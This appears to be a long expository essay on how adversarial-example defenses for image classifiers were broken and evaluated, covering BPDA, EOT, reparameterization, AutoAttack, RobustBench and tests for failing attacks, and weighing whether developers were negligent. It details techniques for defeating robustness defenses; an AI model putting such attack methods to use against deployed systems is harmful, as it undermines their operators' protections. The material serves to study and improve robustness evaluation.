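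Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations. PixelDefend cleans a CIFAR-10 image one colour value at a time, running a neural network for each of the 3,072 values. The gradient through the whole process is roughly a product of 3,072 factors, one per run. If every factor were 0.99, the product would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, and if every factor were 1.01, about 2 × 10¹³. Either way, the gradient gives the attacker little usable information.

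### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the model on the image, and the backward pass works from the output back to the pixels, multiplying the slopes of the steps. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the full defense on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation.

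In the simplest case the defense cleans the image with a function *g* and hands the result to an ordinary classifier *f*. Cleaning hardly changes the image, so *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*, and the attacker can treat the slope of *g* as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker cleans the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and uses that gradient to adjust the uncleaned image. The adaptive attack on the rounding classifier worked this way.

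The general method works on any layer *f*ⁱ that the attacker can approximate with a differentiable function. One such layer is thermometer encoding, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into *l* levels and writes a 1 for every level *k* where the pixel value *x* > *k*/*l*, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful slope. On the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump with a ramp, min(max(*x* − *k*/*l*, 0), 1), which rises steadily once the pixel has passed the level.

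BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with true gradients because each step is slightly wrong. It also has to use the real defense on the forward pass. When the attackers used the stand-in on both passes, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times weaker against thermometer encoding.

### Expectation over transformation

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness by attacking the average. If the defense applies a random transformation *t* from a distribution *T*, the attacker follows the gradient of the expected output, which equals the expected gradient, and estimates it from *k* random draws:

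$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The attacker draws new random transformations at every step, so the altered image cannot become fitted to a few of them. A random sample is enough, so the attacker doesn't need to try every possible transformation. Ten draws per step gave useful gradients in the attack on activation pruning.

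### Reparameterization

Some defenses run an optimization loop on every input, and differentiating through the loop produces vanishing or exploding gradients. Reparameterization avoids the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave alone. The attacker writes *x* = *h*(*z*), where *h* is differentiable and

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

The search then runs over *z*, and the gradient passes through *f*(*h*(*z*)) without touching *g*.

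Defense-GAN shows how this works. It trains a generator *G*, a network that turns a list of random numbers *z* into a picture of a digit, and replaces every input with the closest picture that *G* can draw. Athalye and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures:

$$\min_z\; \lVert G(z)-x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the picture close to the original, the loss ℓ falls as the classifier gets closer to a mistake, and *c* balances the two. The search succeeded on every image, taking less than a minute for each. The changes needed were about 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would pass these pictures through unchanged, so it would give almost no protection.

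### What was public at the deadline

ICLR closed submissions on 27 October 2017. By then the following was public:

- **August 2013.** Bengio, Léonard and Courville described the straight-through estimator, a way of training networks that contain hard thresholds. It treats the threshold as the identity function on the backward pass. Applied to an attack, it is the simplest case of BPDA.
- **May 2016.** Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow described transfer attacks between different kinds of machine-learning model.
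- **April 2017.** Papernot, Goodfellow and four others presented a transfer attack on models whose details the attacker does not know, and discussed gradient masking as an incomplete defense.
- **May 2017.** Carlini and Wagner posted their break of ten detectors. In the same month they presented a strong iterative attack, usually called the C&W attack, which most of the nine groups went on to use.
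- **June 2017.** Mądry and colleagues posted their paper on PGD. He and colleagues showed that combining weak defenses does not make a strong one.
- **July 2017.** Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues posted EOT, which they had devised to make adversarial objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints.

The break of the ten detectors matters most because it was a precedent for the 2018 attacks. A detector is meant to flag adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Six were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker who did not know the detector existed, because the attack was stronger than the ones the developers had tried. One detector that had caught 99 percent of the examples from simple attacks caught 81 percent of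 those from the C&W attack, and raised a false alarm on 28 percent of ordinary images. With attacks tailored to each detector, Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten on CIFAR-10 without visibly changing the images.

One of the ten used dropout, which switches off neurons at random, and flagged any image on which the network's answers varied too much. The first tailored attack failed, and the detector still caught 60 percent of the examples. Carlini and Wagner then sampled *K* fixed copies of the network, each with different neurons switched off, and added up the attack's loss over all of them:

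$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

This attack succeeded 98 percent of the time. It resembles Expectation over Transformation (EOT), but it keeps the same copies throughout instead of drawing new ones. So anyone proposing a randomized defense in October 2017 could have read two published accounts of how to attack such a defense.

In the final version of the paper, presented on 3 November, a week after the ICLR deadline, Carlini and Wagner advised developers not to rely on the fast gradient sign method alone and to show that an attacker who knows the defense still fails. They wrote that many of their recommendations might seem obvious, but that most of the papers they had examined followed none of them.

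The developers could still revise their papers after the deadline, during the discussion with reviewers from 27 November to 5 January. ICLR reserved the right, however, to ignore changes that went well beyond the original scope. Two more relevant results appeared around then. In November Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet, a defense that cleans images before classifying them, and in December Ilyas and colleagues described a defense much like Defense-GAN together with an attack that defeats it.

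Nobody had published BPDA as an attack. The underlying technique was four years old, but its inventors had used it for training, and no paper on adversarial examples had recommended applying it to a defense that developers could not differentiate.

### What careful contemporaries managed

Mądry and colleagues had posted their paper four months before the ICLR deadline. Athalye and colleagues say it included every check for obfuscated gradients that they later recommended. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, who developed cascade adversarial training, ran the C&W attack properly and reported that it reduced their defense's accuracy to 16 percent at a budget of 0.015. Ordinary adversarial training achieves 70 percent or more at the same budget, but ICLR still accepted their paper.

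These two papers show that some researchers in 2017 knew how to test a defense. They are weaker evidence about the particular difficulties the other seven groups faced. Adversarial training leaves a model's gradients usable, so standard attacks worked on both defenses without modification, and neither group had to invent a new one.

### Random resizing and padding

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resized each image to a random size and placed it at a random position on a blank background, which gave 12,528 possible patterns. They acknowledged that the strongest attack would account for every pattern, but called it "computationally impossible" and built a smaller attack that had to fool the model under 21 chosen patterns at once.

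This was a kind of adaptive attack, and its results suggested a better one. With the C&W attack tuned to a single pattern, the defended version of one standard network kept 97.4 percent accuracy. Tuning to 21 patterns reduced that to 62.9 percent. Accuracy on the 21 patterns themselves was only 0.6 percent, which means that the attack had overfitted to them and did not carry over well to others. The usual remedy for overfitting is more data. EOT, which had been public for three months, supplies it by drawing new patterns at each step. It cut accuracy to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

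Xie and colleagues reported their lowest figure for this network, 32.8 percent, under the single-step fast gradient sign method. It isn't directly comparable with the 62.9 percent, because the two attacks measure the size of a change differently, but it should have raised doubts that the iterative attack was working well.

Two things count in the developers' favour. Carlini and Wagner had found that dropout forced attacks on CIFAR-10 to make changes about five times as large, and so had called randomization the most promising direction for future work. The defense had also come second of 107 in a public competition, against 156 attacks. But the competition tested every defense on the same adversarial images, so none of the attacks was tailored to this one.

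The overclaim was negligent. Xie and colleagues had identified the right attack, but they dismissed it because they mistakenly assumed it required trying every pattern. Two published papers had shown that a sample of patterns was enough. Xie and colleagues cited neither, though they did cite, as examples of progress, two of the papers whose detectors Carlini and Wagner had broken.

### Activation pruning and the attackers' own mistake

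Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, randomly switched off neurons in every layer of a trained network, with more active neurons more likely to be kept. Athalye and colleagues criticised them for testing the defense with only a single gradient step. The March 2018 version of the paper does rely on single steps for most of its results, but it averages up to 1,000 random gradients for each step, so the developers had independently worked out the principle behind EOT. That version also reports an iterative attack. When each pixel could change by at most 4 colour levels out of 255, the attack ran for only four iterations, changing each pixel by one level each time, whereas Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for between 100 and 10,000 iterations.

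The iterative white-box attack left 76.7 percent accuracy. Dhillon and colleagues also ran a transfer attack, building adversarial examples on the original network without pruning, which left only 50.8 percent. An attacker with full knowledge of the defense can always use the transfer attack, so the white-box attack should have lowered accuracy at least as much. They noticed the gap and explained correctly that gradients through the pruned network are noisy and take a lot of computation. This meant that their white-box attack was too weak to support a claim of robustness, but they still concluded that pruning protects networks against adversarial examples.

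Dhillon and Carlini (2020) later reported, in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, that the break was faulty because the attackers had not tested the real defense. The original defense averages the model's output over many forward passes. Carlini, who wrote the attackers' copy, left this step out. To raise the copy's ordinary accuracy to the published figure of about 83 percent, he had to sample twice as many neurons as the developers prescribed, which switched off fewer of them and weakened the defense. Against a correct copy, the 2018 attack produced the intended wrong label less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 iterations.

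Dhillon and Carlini then tried a transfer attack from the unpruned network, which produced the intended wrong label on 70 percent of images. This result led them to use the pruned network for the forward pass and the unpruned one for gradients, a form of BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 0.1 percent.

On the 2018 evidence, the developers were at fault for not combining EOT with a proper iterative attack, but the erratum shows that this combination would probably have left the defense looking strong. The transfer attack, which was older and needed less computation, would have exposed most of the flaw, because an attack that produces a chosen wrong label on 70 percent of images leaves at most 30 percent correctly classified. The developers had run a transfer attack themselves, so their decisive failure was in how they interpreted the result. That failure was negligent even though BPDA did not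 yet exist.

The attackers fell short in a similar way. Dhillon and Carlini wrote that the need for a different setting should have revealed the mistake at the time. For more than two years, the published break rested on faulty evidence even though its conclusion was correct, much like the charge made by Clifford's accusers. Carlini took sole responsibility for the error, and he and Dhillon credited its discovery to both groups having released their code. When someone claims to have broken a defense, its developer is therefore entitled to check that the attacker attacked the right thing.

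### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy, Raffel and Goodfellow knew that they could not differentiate through thermometer encoding, so they built an attack that searches over the ones and zeros, and also used it for adversarial training. The combined defense kept 80 percent accuracy against this attack, and Athalye and colleagues reproduced the figure. But the training had made the model resistant only to a weak attack. When Athalye and colleagues used a stronger one, BPDA, accuracy fell to 30 percent, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

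The developers had done more than most by designing an attack for their own defense. But they had also run a transfer attack from a standard adversarially trained model, which left accuracy at 67 percent. Accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so their own data ruled out the 80 percent they claimed. Reducing accuracy from 67 to 30 percent required BPDA, which they could not have looked up. Claiming 80 percent was therefore careless, but missing the further drop to 30 was much more excusable.

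The developers could not claim to be unaware of gradient masking, because Goodfellow also co-wrote the April 2017 paper that discussed it. His involvement can support a finding of negligence, since it shows that the developers had the relevant knowledge, but it can also support one of honest error, since it shows that the flaw was easy to miss even with that knowledge.

### Input transformations

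Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five ways of altering an image before classification. The two strongest were total variance minimization, which drops random pixels and fills the gaps as smoothly as possible, and image quilting, which rebuilds the image out of small patches from a database of clean photographs. None of the attackers in their experiments knew about the transformation. Guo and colleagues reported that the best defense stopped 60 percent of attacks by an attacker who had the model's weights, and 90 percent by one who did not.

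Athalye and colleagues beat cropping and rescaling with EOT, beat colour reduction and JPEG compression with BPDA, and used both techniques together on the two strongest defenses. Accuracy fell to zero at the smallest budget in the original paper.

Whether this counts as a break depends on what Guo and colleagues had claimed. They tested the defense against an attacker who does not know about it, and those results remain valid. But they also cited Kerckhoffs's principle against rival defenses, set out to build a defense that works when the attacker has information about it, and argued that a random transformation without usable gradients is hard to attack "even when the adversary knows both" the classifier and the transformation. They did not test that argument, and the new attacks refuted it.

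"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" came close to anticipating the attack that broke its quilting defense. In explaining why quilting is difficult to attack, the paper mentions differentiable approximations, the family that includes BPDA, and says that one step of the quilting algorithm complicates their use. It leaves attacks designed for its own defenses to future work.

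That openness reduces the developers' fault, since a careful reader could see which attacker the numbers covered. A reasonable attempt in October 2017 might also have failed to break quilting, because the successful attack needed BPDA. But EOT, which was already published, was enough on its own to break cropping and rescaling, so the broad claim about them was negligent. For quilting, the developers' mistake was to present a conjecture as a property of the defense.

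### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) hypothesized that adversarial images are improbable. They trained a model to estimate an image's probability, then used it to shift each input towards a more probable image nearby. Their main result, which included adversarial training, was a rise in CIFAR-10 accuracy from 32 to 70 percent under the strongest attack they tried. Without adversarial training, they claimed 46 percent accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.031.

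Song and colleagues wrote that they considered only white-box attacks on PixelDefend, but they defined these as attacks with access to the classifier's weights. The attacks in their main tests ignored PixelDefend's cleaning step. According to Athalye and colleagues, Song's group dismissed an attack on the whole system because it would take too much computation and its gradients would vanish. BPDA avoided both problems by treating the cleaning step as the identity on the backward pass, and it reduced accuracy to 9 percent. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained model gave no benefit over adversarial training alone.

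PixelDefend's failure is the most excusable of the seven. Athalye and colleagues confirmed that leaving the cleaning step out of the attack did not work, and differentiating through 3,072 successive networks did not work either. To find the attack that did, the developers would have had to think of BPDA. But they knew they had not tried to attack the whole system, and the term "white-box" suggested to readers that they had. Missing the attack was an honest error, but they should have stated their claim more narrowly.

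Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa went further in *Defense-GAN* (2018) and attacked the whole system by differentiating through the optimization loop. They allowed changes of any size, yet the attack fooled their most vulnerable model only 30 percent of the time and their strongest less than 5 percent. With no limit on the change, a working attack should succeed every time, so these low rates showed that the attack was not working. They nonetheless concluded that Defense-GAN was effective against most commonly considered attacks without assuming any particular one.

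The developers of Defense-GAN could have found the reparameterized attack in 2017. The C&W attack, which they used, already searches over a substitute variable to keep pixel values in the valid range, and Ilyas and colleagues independently developed nearly the same attack on generated images within two months of the deadline. But the reparameterized attack would not have broken Defense-GAN as implemented, because the defense finds the closest generated image only approximately, and this process tends to change the adversarial image and spoil it. Athalye and colleagues had to use BPDA, which succeeded on just 45 percent of images. Defense-GAN therefore had some robustness, partly by accident. The developers can be excused for missing BPDA, but they could have seen without any new technique that an unlimited attack with a 5 percent success rate was not a valid test.

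### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours are spread in the representations at a network's layers. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), Ma, Li and colleagues reported that adversarial examples score much higher than ordinary images, and trained a detector on the difference. They tried an attack meant to fool the network while keeping the score low, but it never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues found that it failed because it moves the image relative to its current neighbours, and the image acquires new neighbours as it moves.

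A much simpler attack used the C&W attack's confidence setting, which controls how strongly the model must favor the wrong label. Athalye and colleagues raised this setting, ignored the detector, and reduced accuracy to 2 percent. The detector passed 97 percent of these examples as harmless, compared with 98 percent of unaltered images. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, independently reported weaknesses against examples of varying confidence and against transfer attacks. Carlini and Wagner had already used high-confidence examples against detectors, in a paper that Ma and colleagues cited. Raising the confidence was the easiest test in this group to run, because it meant changing one number in an attack the developers already had.

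This would be plainly negligent as validation of a defense. The developers told Athalye and colleagues that they had never intended the detector as a defense, only as a way to study adversarial examples. A study of what adversarial examples have in common needs less evidence than a security claim. But the developers said this in private correspondence, and the paper reported a tailored attack that failed every time, which is the kind of evidence people offer for a defense.

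### How far novelty is an excuse

Several facts support leniency towards the whole group. BPDA was new, and five of the seven breaks used it in some form, counting the corrected attack on pruning. Dhillon and Carlini also warn that BPDA often makes an attack less effective unless it is applied very carefully, so a developer who had thought of it might have tried it, failed and felt reassured. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini credits the developers with serious effort and observes that most of the papers spend about half their length on testing. He also describes the practices he criticises as standard at the time.

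Under *The T.J. Hooper*, following standard practice does not rule out negligence when the danger is known, and gradient masking was a known danger. The papers on PixelDefend, Defense-GAN and the input transformations all describe their defenses as hard to differentiate through. They treat this as an obstacle for the attacker, although the literature had already described it as a weakness in the test. Fault depends on whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable, and it was for all of these defenses, even where the particular attack was not.

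The field's youth is a better excuse for earlier work. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, recalls that the field was "rather immature" when he carried out his attacks before the ICLR 2018 study, and says he won't complain about those defenses. He does not excuse the 2018 defenses in the same way. He describes them as hard for standard attacks to optimize against but vulnerable to slightly modified versions of those attacks. However, Carlini helped break these defenses, and a modification can seem slighter to the person who found it than it would have seemed to anyone else in October 2017. This caution matters most for PixelDefend and quilting, which no published technique would have broken. It matters little for random resizing, because the technique needed to break it was already published, or for pruning, thermometer encoding and Defense-GAN, because their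 developers already had results that contradicted their claims.

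## Whether the published testing guidelines set a standard of care

The developers at ICLR 2018 had to piece together advice on testing from scattered attack papers. Carlini (2018) put the advice in one place in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*. His main requirement was that developers try to defeat their own defense once they have fully specified it. To show why stopping known attacks is not enough, he used a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which anyone can read by moving the letters back. Moving them 14 places instead would stop that attack without making the cipher any more secure. Carlini counted more than 200 papers on defenses, and well over half presented defenses that already stopped attackers who used only existing methods.

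Carlini and colleagues replaced his list in February 2019 with *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Its nine authors worked at Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen, and included Goodfellow and Mądry, who had developed defenses. The paper sets out the rules on threat models described earlier, which a claim must follow before anyone can refute it, and adds a long checklist of tests. No professional body had asked the group to write a standard, so the checklist's authority rests on its authors' experience and the reasons they give for each item.

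### What each test catches

Many of the tests compare two results when a developer can predict which should be higher. An iterative attack should do at least as well as a single-step one, because it can keep improving on its first step. If it does worse, as it seemed to when random resizing and padding was evaluated, it is probably not working. An attack's success rate should also rise with the perturbation budget, since a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one allows. An attacker who can change each pixel by half its range can turn any image into the same solid grey. No model can do better than guessing at that budget, so if a developer measures higher accuracy, the attack is faulty.

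White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, because a white-box attacker can also use every black-box method. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend running some attacks that do not need the defended model's gradients. Gradient-free attacks query the model and learn from its confidence scores, or sometimes only its final label. For transfer attacks, they suggest generating them on a similar model, ideally the same network without the defense. If either kind succeeds where the white-box attack fails, the likely cause is gradient masking. However, randomized models usually defeated the gradient-free attacks available in 2019.

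Carlini and colleagues chiefly call for adaptive attacks on the full defense, with a loss function that suits it. Tests like PixelDefend's fall short of this because the attack ignored the cleaning step. They recommend using BPDA on components that block gradients, and averaging over random draws when a defense is randomized. They also suggest fixing the random numbers and attacking again. If the attack still fails, randomness cannot be the reason, and the attack probably needs repair. To check that an attack has run for long enough, a developer can double the number of steps and see whether it succeeds more often.

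Developers should also combine attacks image by image. Let *s*(*a*(*x*)) be 1 if the model still classifies image *x* correctly after attack *a*, and 0 otherwise. The figure to report is

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \min_{a}\ s(a(x)) \qquad\text{rather than}\qquad \min_{a}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ s(a(x))$$

The expression on the right gives the accuracy under the single best attack. In the earlier example, where two attacks succeed on different images, that accuracy is 60 percent, while the expression on the left gives 20 percent.

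Developers should release their code and trained models so that others can check their work, because even careful tests can contain subtle errors. Otherwise, others have to rebuild the defense themselves. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defenses as attacking them, and their copy of activation pruning was faulty.

### What omission and compliance prove

Carlini and colleagues warn against using the checklist to decide whether an evaluation passes, because its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses known, did not meet every item, and a completely ineffective defense could probably meet them all.

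An unexplained omission is still evidence of carelessness. Carlini and colleagues included each item on the checklist because they knew of several broken defenses whose flaws it would have revealed. The checklist therefore shows which failures were foreseeable from February 2019, much as the 1951 textbook did for cracked ampoules in *Roe*. Most of the tests also take little extra work, since they reuse attacks the developer already has. Carlini and colleagues suggest that anyone who deliberately departs from the most serious items may wish to justify doing so. When a developer leaves gaps unexplained, as happened with a later defense called Sabre, readers cannot tell whether they were considered choices or oversights.

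Some omissions have a good explanation. BPDA is unnecessary for a model whose gradients already work, and a defense that never rejects an input has no rejection threshold to test. The adversarial training paper appeared in 2017, so its evaluation could not have followed a list published in 2019.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) reported in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that developers had mostly neglected the guidelines because they were hard to apply, and that researchers had overturned the results of thirteen defenses published after the guidelines. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, such widespread neglect is a poor excuse, because it would show only that a whole field had lagged behind a known danger.

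Full compliance with the checklist is weaker evidence than it appears, because a developer can run every test badly. An attack with too few steps or the wrong loss function still produces a result to report. The checklist also records past failures, and its authors expected the common flaws to change over time, so a new defense may fail in a way the list does not cover. Most importantly, the checklist cannot measure whether developers stopped defending their idea and tried as hard as possible to break it, an effort its authors considered essential.

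Following the guidelines should still count in a developer's favor. Someone who ran the tests competently, investigated odd results and still missed an attack has a good claim to honest error. A critic who alleges negligence should then have to name the further test that a competent researcher would have run. The guidelines are therefore evidence about reasonable care, but whether a developer was negligent still depends on the particular defense.

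### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that even developers who tried to follow the guidelines could overestimate robustness. They blamed the lack of a test that worked without manual tuning for each new defense. Their solution, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as vulnerable if any of them succeeds.

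Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They begin with large steps, halve the size when progress stalls, and resume from the best point found so far. The two versions use different loss functions, because the usual one, cross-entropy, can fail for a purely numerical reason. If *z*ᵢ is the model's score for class *i* and *p*ᵢ the probability computed from it, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

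$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose a model with two classes gives the true class a score of 3 and the other a score of 1. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes none of the model's answers, but the wrong class now has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the number format networks normally use, so the computer rounds it to zero. Both terms of the gradient then become zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

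The second version avoids this problem with the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

This loss takes the closest rival's score minus the true class's score and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the result, because both differences grow by the same factor. On one CIFAR-10 model with badly scaled scores, the cross-entropy version of the attack left 79.67 percent accuracy, and a version using this loss left 41.16 percent.

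The remaining attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, which tries random changes without using gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of them. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The robust accuracy of one defense for handwritten digits fell from 64.25 percent to zero. The one model that did not score lower was within 0.03 points of its reported figure, and its developers had restarted PGD 180 times.

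These results lowered the burden of adequate testing. AutoAttack needed about as much computation as developers already used on average, and its code was public. From 2020 on, a developer who tested an ordinary image classifier with only a short PGD attack was skipping a stronger test that took little more effort. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the best possible attack.

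### RobustBench and its entry rules

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, used AutoAttack to build a public leaderboard in which everyone faces the same test. They admit a model only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients are generally not zero.
- It always gives the same output for the same input.
- It does not run an optimization loop on each input.

These conditions exclude defenses that make standard attacks fail without necessarily adding robustness. Thermometer encoding, random resizing and Defense-GAN would each have broken one of them. Some certified methods depend on randomness, but Croce and colleagues knew of no standard attack that was reliable for all randomized models. A developer whose defense breaks one of the conditions can still run AutoAttack privately, but should treat a good result with caution because the test is least dependable for such defenses.

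A model can also meet the conditions and still get a score that overstates its robustness. Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for their defense, but AutoAttack measured 18.5 percent. In that test, Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had finished, which is a sign of gradient masking. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times, accuracy fell to 7.4 percent. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the result by more than 0.2 points. The leaderboard also accepts lower figures from outside researchers who design their own attacks.

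Croce and colleagues add that a good score does not guarantee safety in a deployed system, where attackers may not limit themselves to small changes. A developer who cites the leaderboard as proof of general security therefore claims more than its creators do.

### Indicators of a failing attack

AutoAttack helps with the choice of attack, but a developer also needs to know whether the chosen attack worked. Pintor and colleagues wrote six automatic checks for this:

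- **Unavailable gradients.** The gradient is zero or the software cannot compute it. The remedy is BPDA.
- **Unstable predictions.** The loss changes by at least 10 percent on average within a tiny distance of the image. The remedy is EOT.
- **Silent success.** The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later point that does not fool the model. The remedy is to keep the best point.
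- **Incomplete optimization.** The loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps. The remedy is more steps or larger ones.
- **Transfer failure.** The altered image fools a stand-in model but not the real defense. The remedy is an attack that accounts for the whole defense.
- **Unconstrained failure.** The attack fails even with no limit on the change. The remedy is a different loss function.

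For example, the original test of a defense that combined several networks used ten steps of PGD and left 48 percent accuracy. The checks showed that the attack had not finished, and 100 steps reduced accuracy to zero. Automated attacks can still overestimate a defense's accuracy, as they did for one based on JPEG compression. The two PGD attacks from AutoAttack left 51 and 70 percent accuracy because they could only attack the network without the compression and transfer the results. An attack that used BPDA to include the compression left 1 percent.

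The checks can err in both directions. Pintor and colleagues warn that passing them does not prove robustness, because they cover only known failures. They also ran the two PGD attacks on six well-regarded models, and the unconstrained attack failed on some images for each model. They concluded that the published tests of these models were unreliable. That is a reasonable criticism of the attack, but it does not show that the models' robustness was seriously overstated. One of the six, by Carmon and colleagues, had a reported accuracy of 62.5 percent, and AutoAttack lowered it only to 59.53. A warning from the checks gives the developer a reason to investigate, and the developer becomes careless by ignoring it.

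### Planting a flaw for the attack to find

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack by giving it a model that they know to be vulnerable. For each image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Keep the defended network except for its last layer.
2. Create random variations of the image, some well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its edge.
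3. Train a new last layer to separate the inner variations from those at the edge. Skip the image if the separation is not perfect.
4. Run the developer's original attack on this modified network.

The original image now belongs to the inner class, so every variation at the edge is an adversarial example within the budget. If the attack finds none, it is too weak to support a claim of robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues also try about the same number of random changes to make sure the planted flaw is not too easy to find.

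Detectors need an extra test. An attack that ignores the detector might pass the basic test because the detector rarely reacts to the artificial task. In the inverted test, the attack must therefore find an example that the detector *does* flag. An attack has to pass both tests to show that it can take account of the detector.

Eleven of thirteen published defense evaluations failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. The stronger attacks that broke these defenses passed the test.

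Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defense paper to a mathematical proof. A reader can reject a proof by pointing to a mistake in one line, without showing that the theorem is false. Likewise, a failed test shows that the evaluation is inadequate, even if the defense later turns out to be robust. Readers can therefore identify the kind of carelessness Clifford described, in which a belief turns out to be true by luck and no one notices that it lacked grounds.

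Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the flaws in the real model may be harder to find than the planted one. The test also needs a suitable last layer, which some architectures lack. Zimmermann and colleagues expect developers of unusual defenses to design their own version of the test, which again leaves room for mistakes.

### Defenses that passed standard checks

The table compares accuracy under a standard attack with accuracy under an attack that took account of the defense. All three defenses had given reassuring results.

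| Defense | Test set | Under the standard attack | Under the tailored attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric noise injection | 100 ImageNet classes, 4/255 | 60.60% (PGD) | 44.50% | Popovic and colleagues |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 61.8% (AutoAttack) | 10.9% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 47.9% (AutoAttack) | 13.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
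| Dummy classes | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 58.61% (AutoAttack) | 29.52% | Yu and colleagues |
| Dummy classes | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 25.20% (AutoAttack) | 10.55% | Yu and colleagues |

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of gradient masking: single-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, attacks with no limit on perturbation size sometimes fail, random sampling finds adversarial examples, and a larger perturbation budget does not increase success. They warned that the list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that it nonetheless became common to conclude that a defense did not rely on masking if it showed none of the signs.

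Parametric noise injection adds random noise inside a network that also undergoes adversarial training, and its developers had reported none of the five signs. In the experiment shown in the table, Popovic and colleagues compared it with the same network trained without noise. The plain network kept 50.94 percent accuracy under PGD, and the noise seemed to add almost ten points. But when the attack averaged its gradients over 25 random draws, the noisy network did about six points worse than the plain one. Adversarial training still made the noisy network considerably robust, so its developers had overclaimed only the benefit of the noise.

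This mistake was foreseeable. EOT, the one test designed for randomness, had been public since 2017 and is not among the five signs. Developers who took the absence of those signs as sufficient evidence that a defense worked did so despite the warning published with the list.

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a defense that shows a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. The combining rule, CrossMax, subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across layers, and then takes a high-ranking but not top value for each class.

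The developers had a better reason for confidence than a good AutoAttack result. When they started from a blank image and changed it, with no limit on the size of the changes, until the model classified it as a cat, the result had visible cat-like features. Robust models often behave this way, so the result suggested that the gradients were useful. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, point out that interpretable changes don't prove a model is robust. An earlier defense, ME-Net, had also produced them and turned out to have little robustness.

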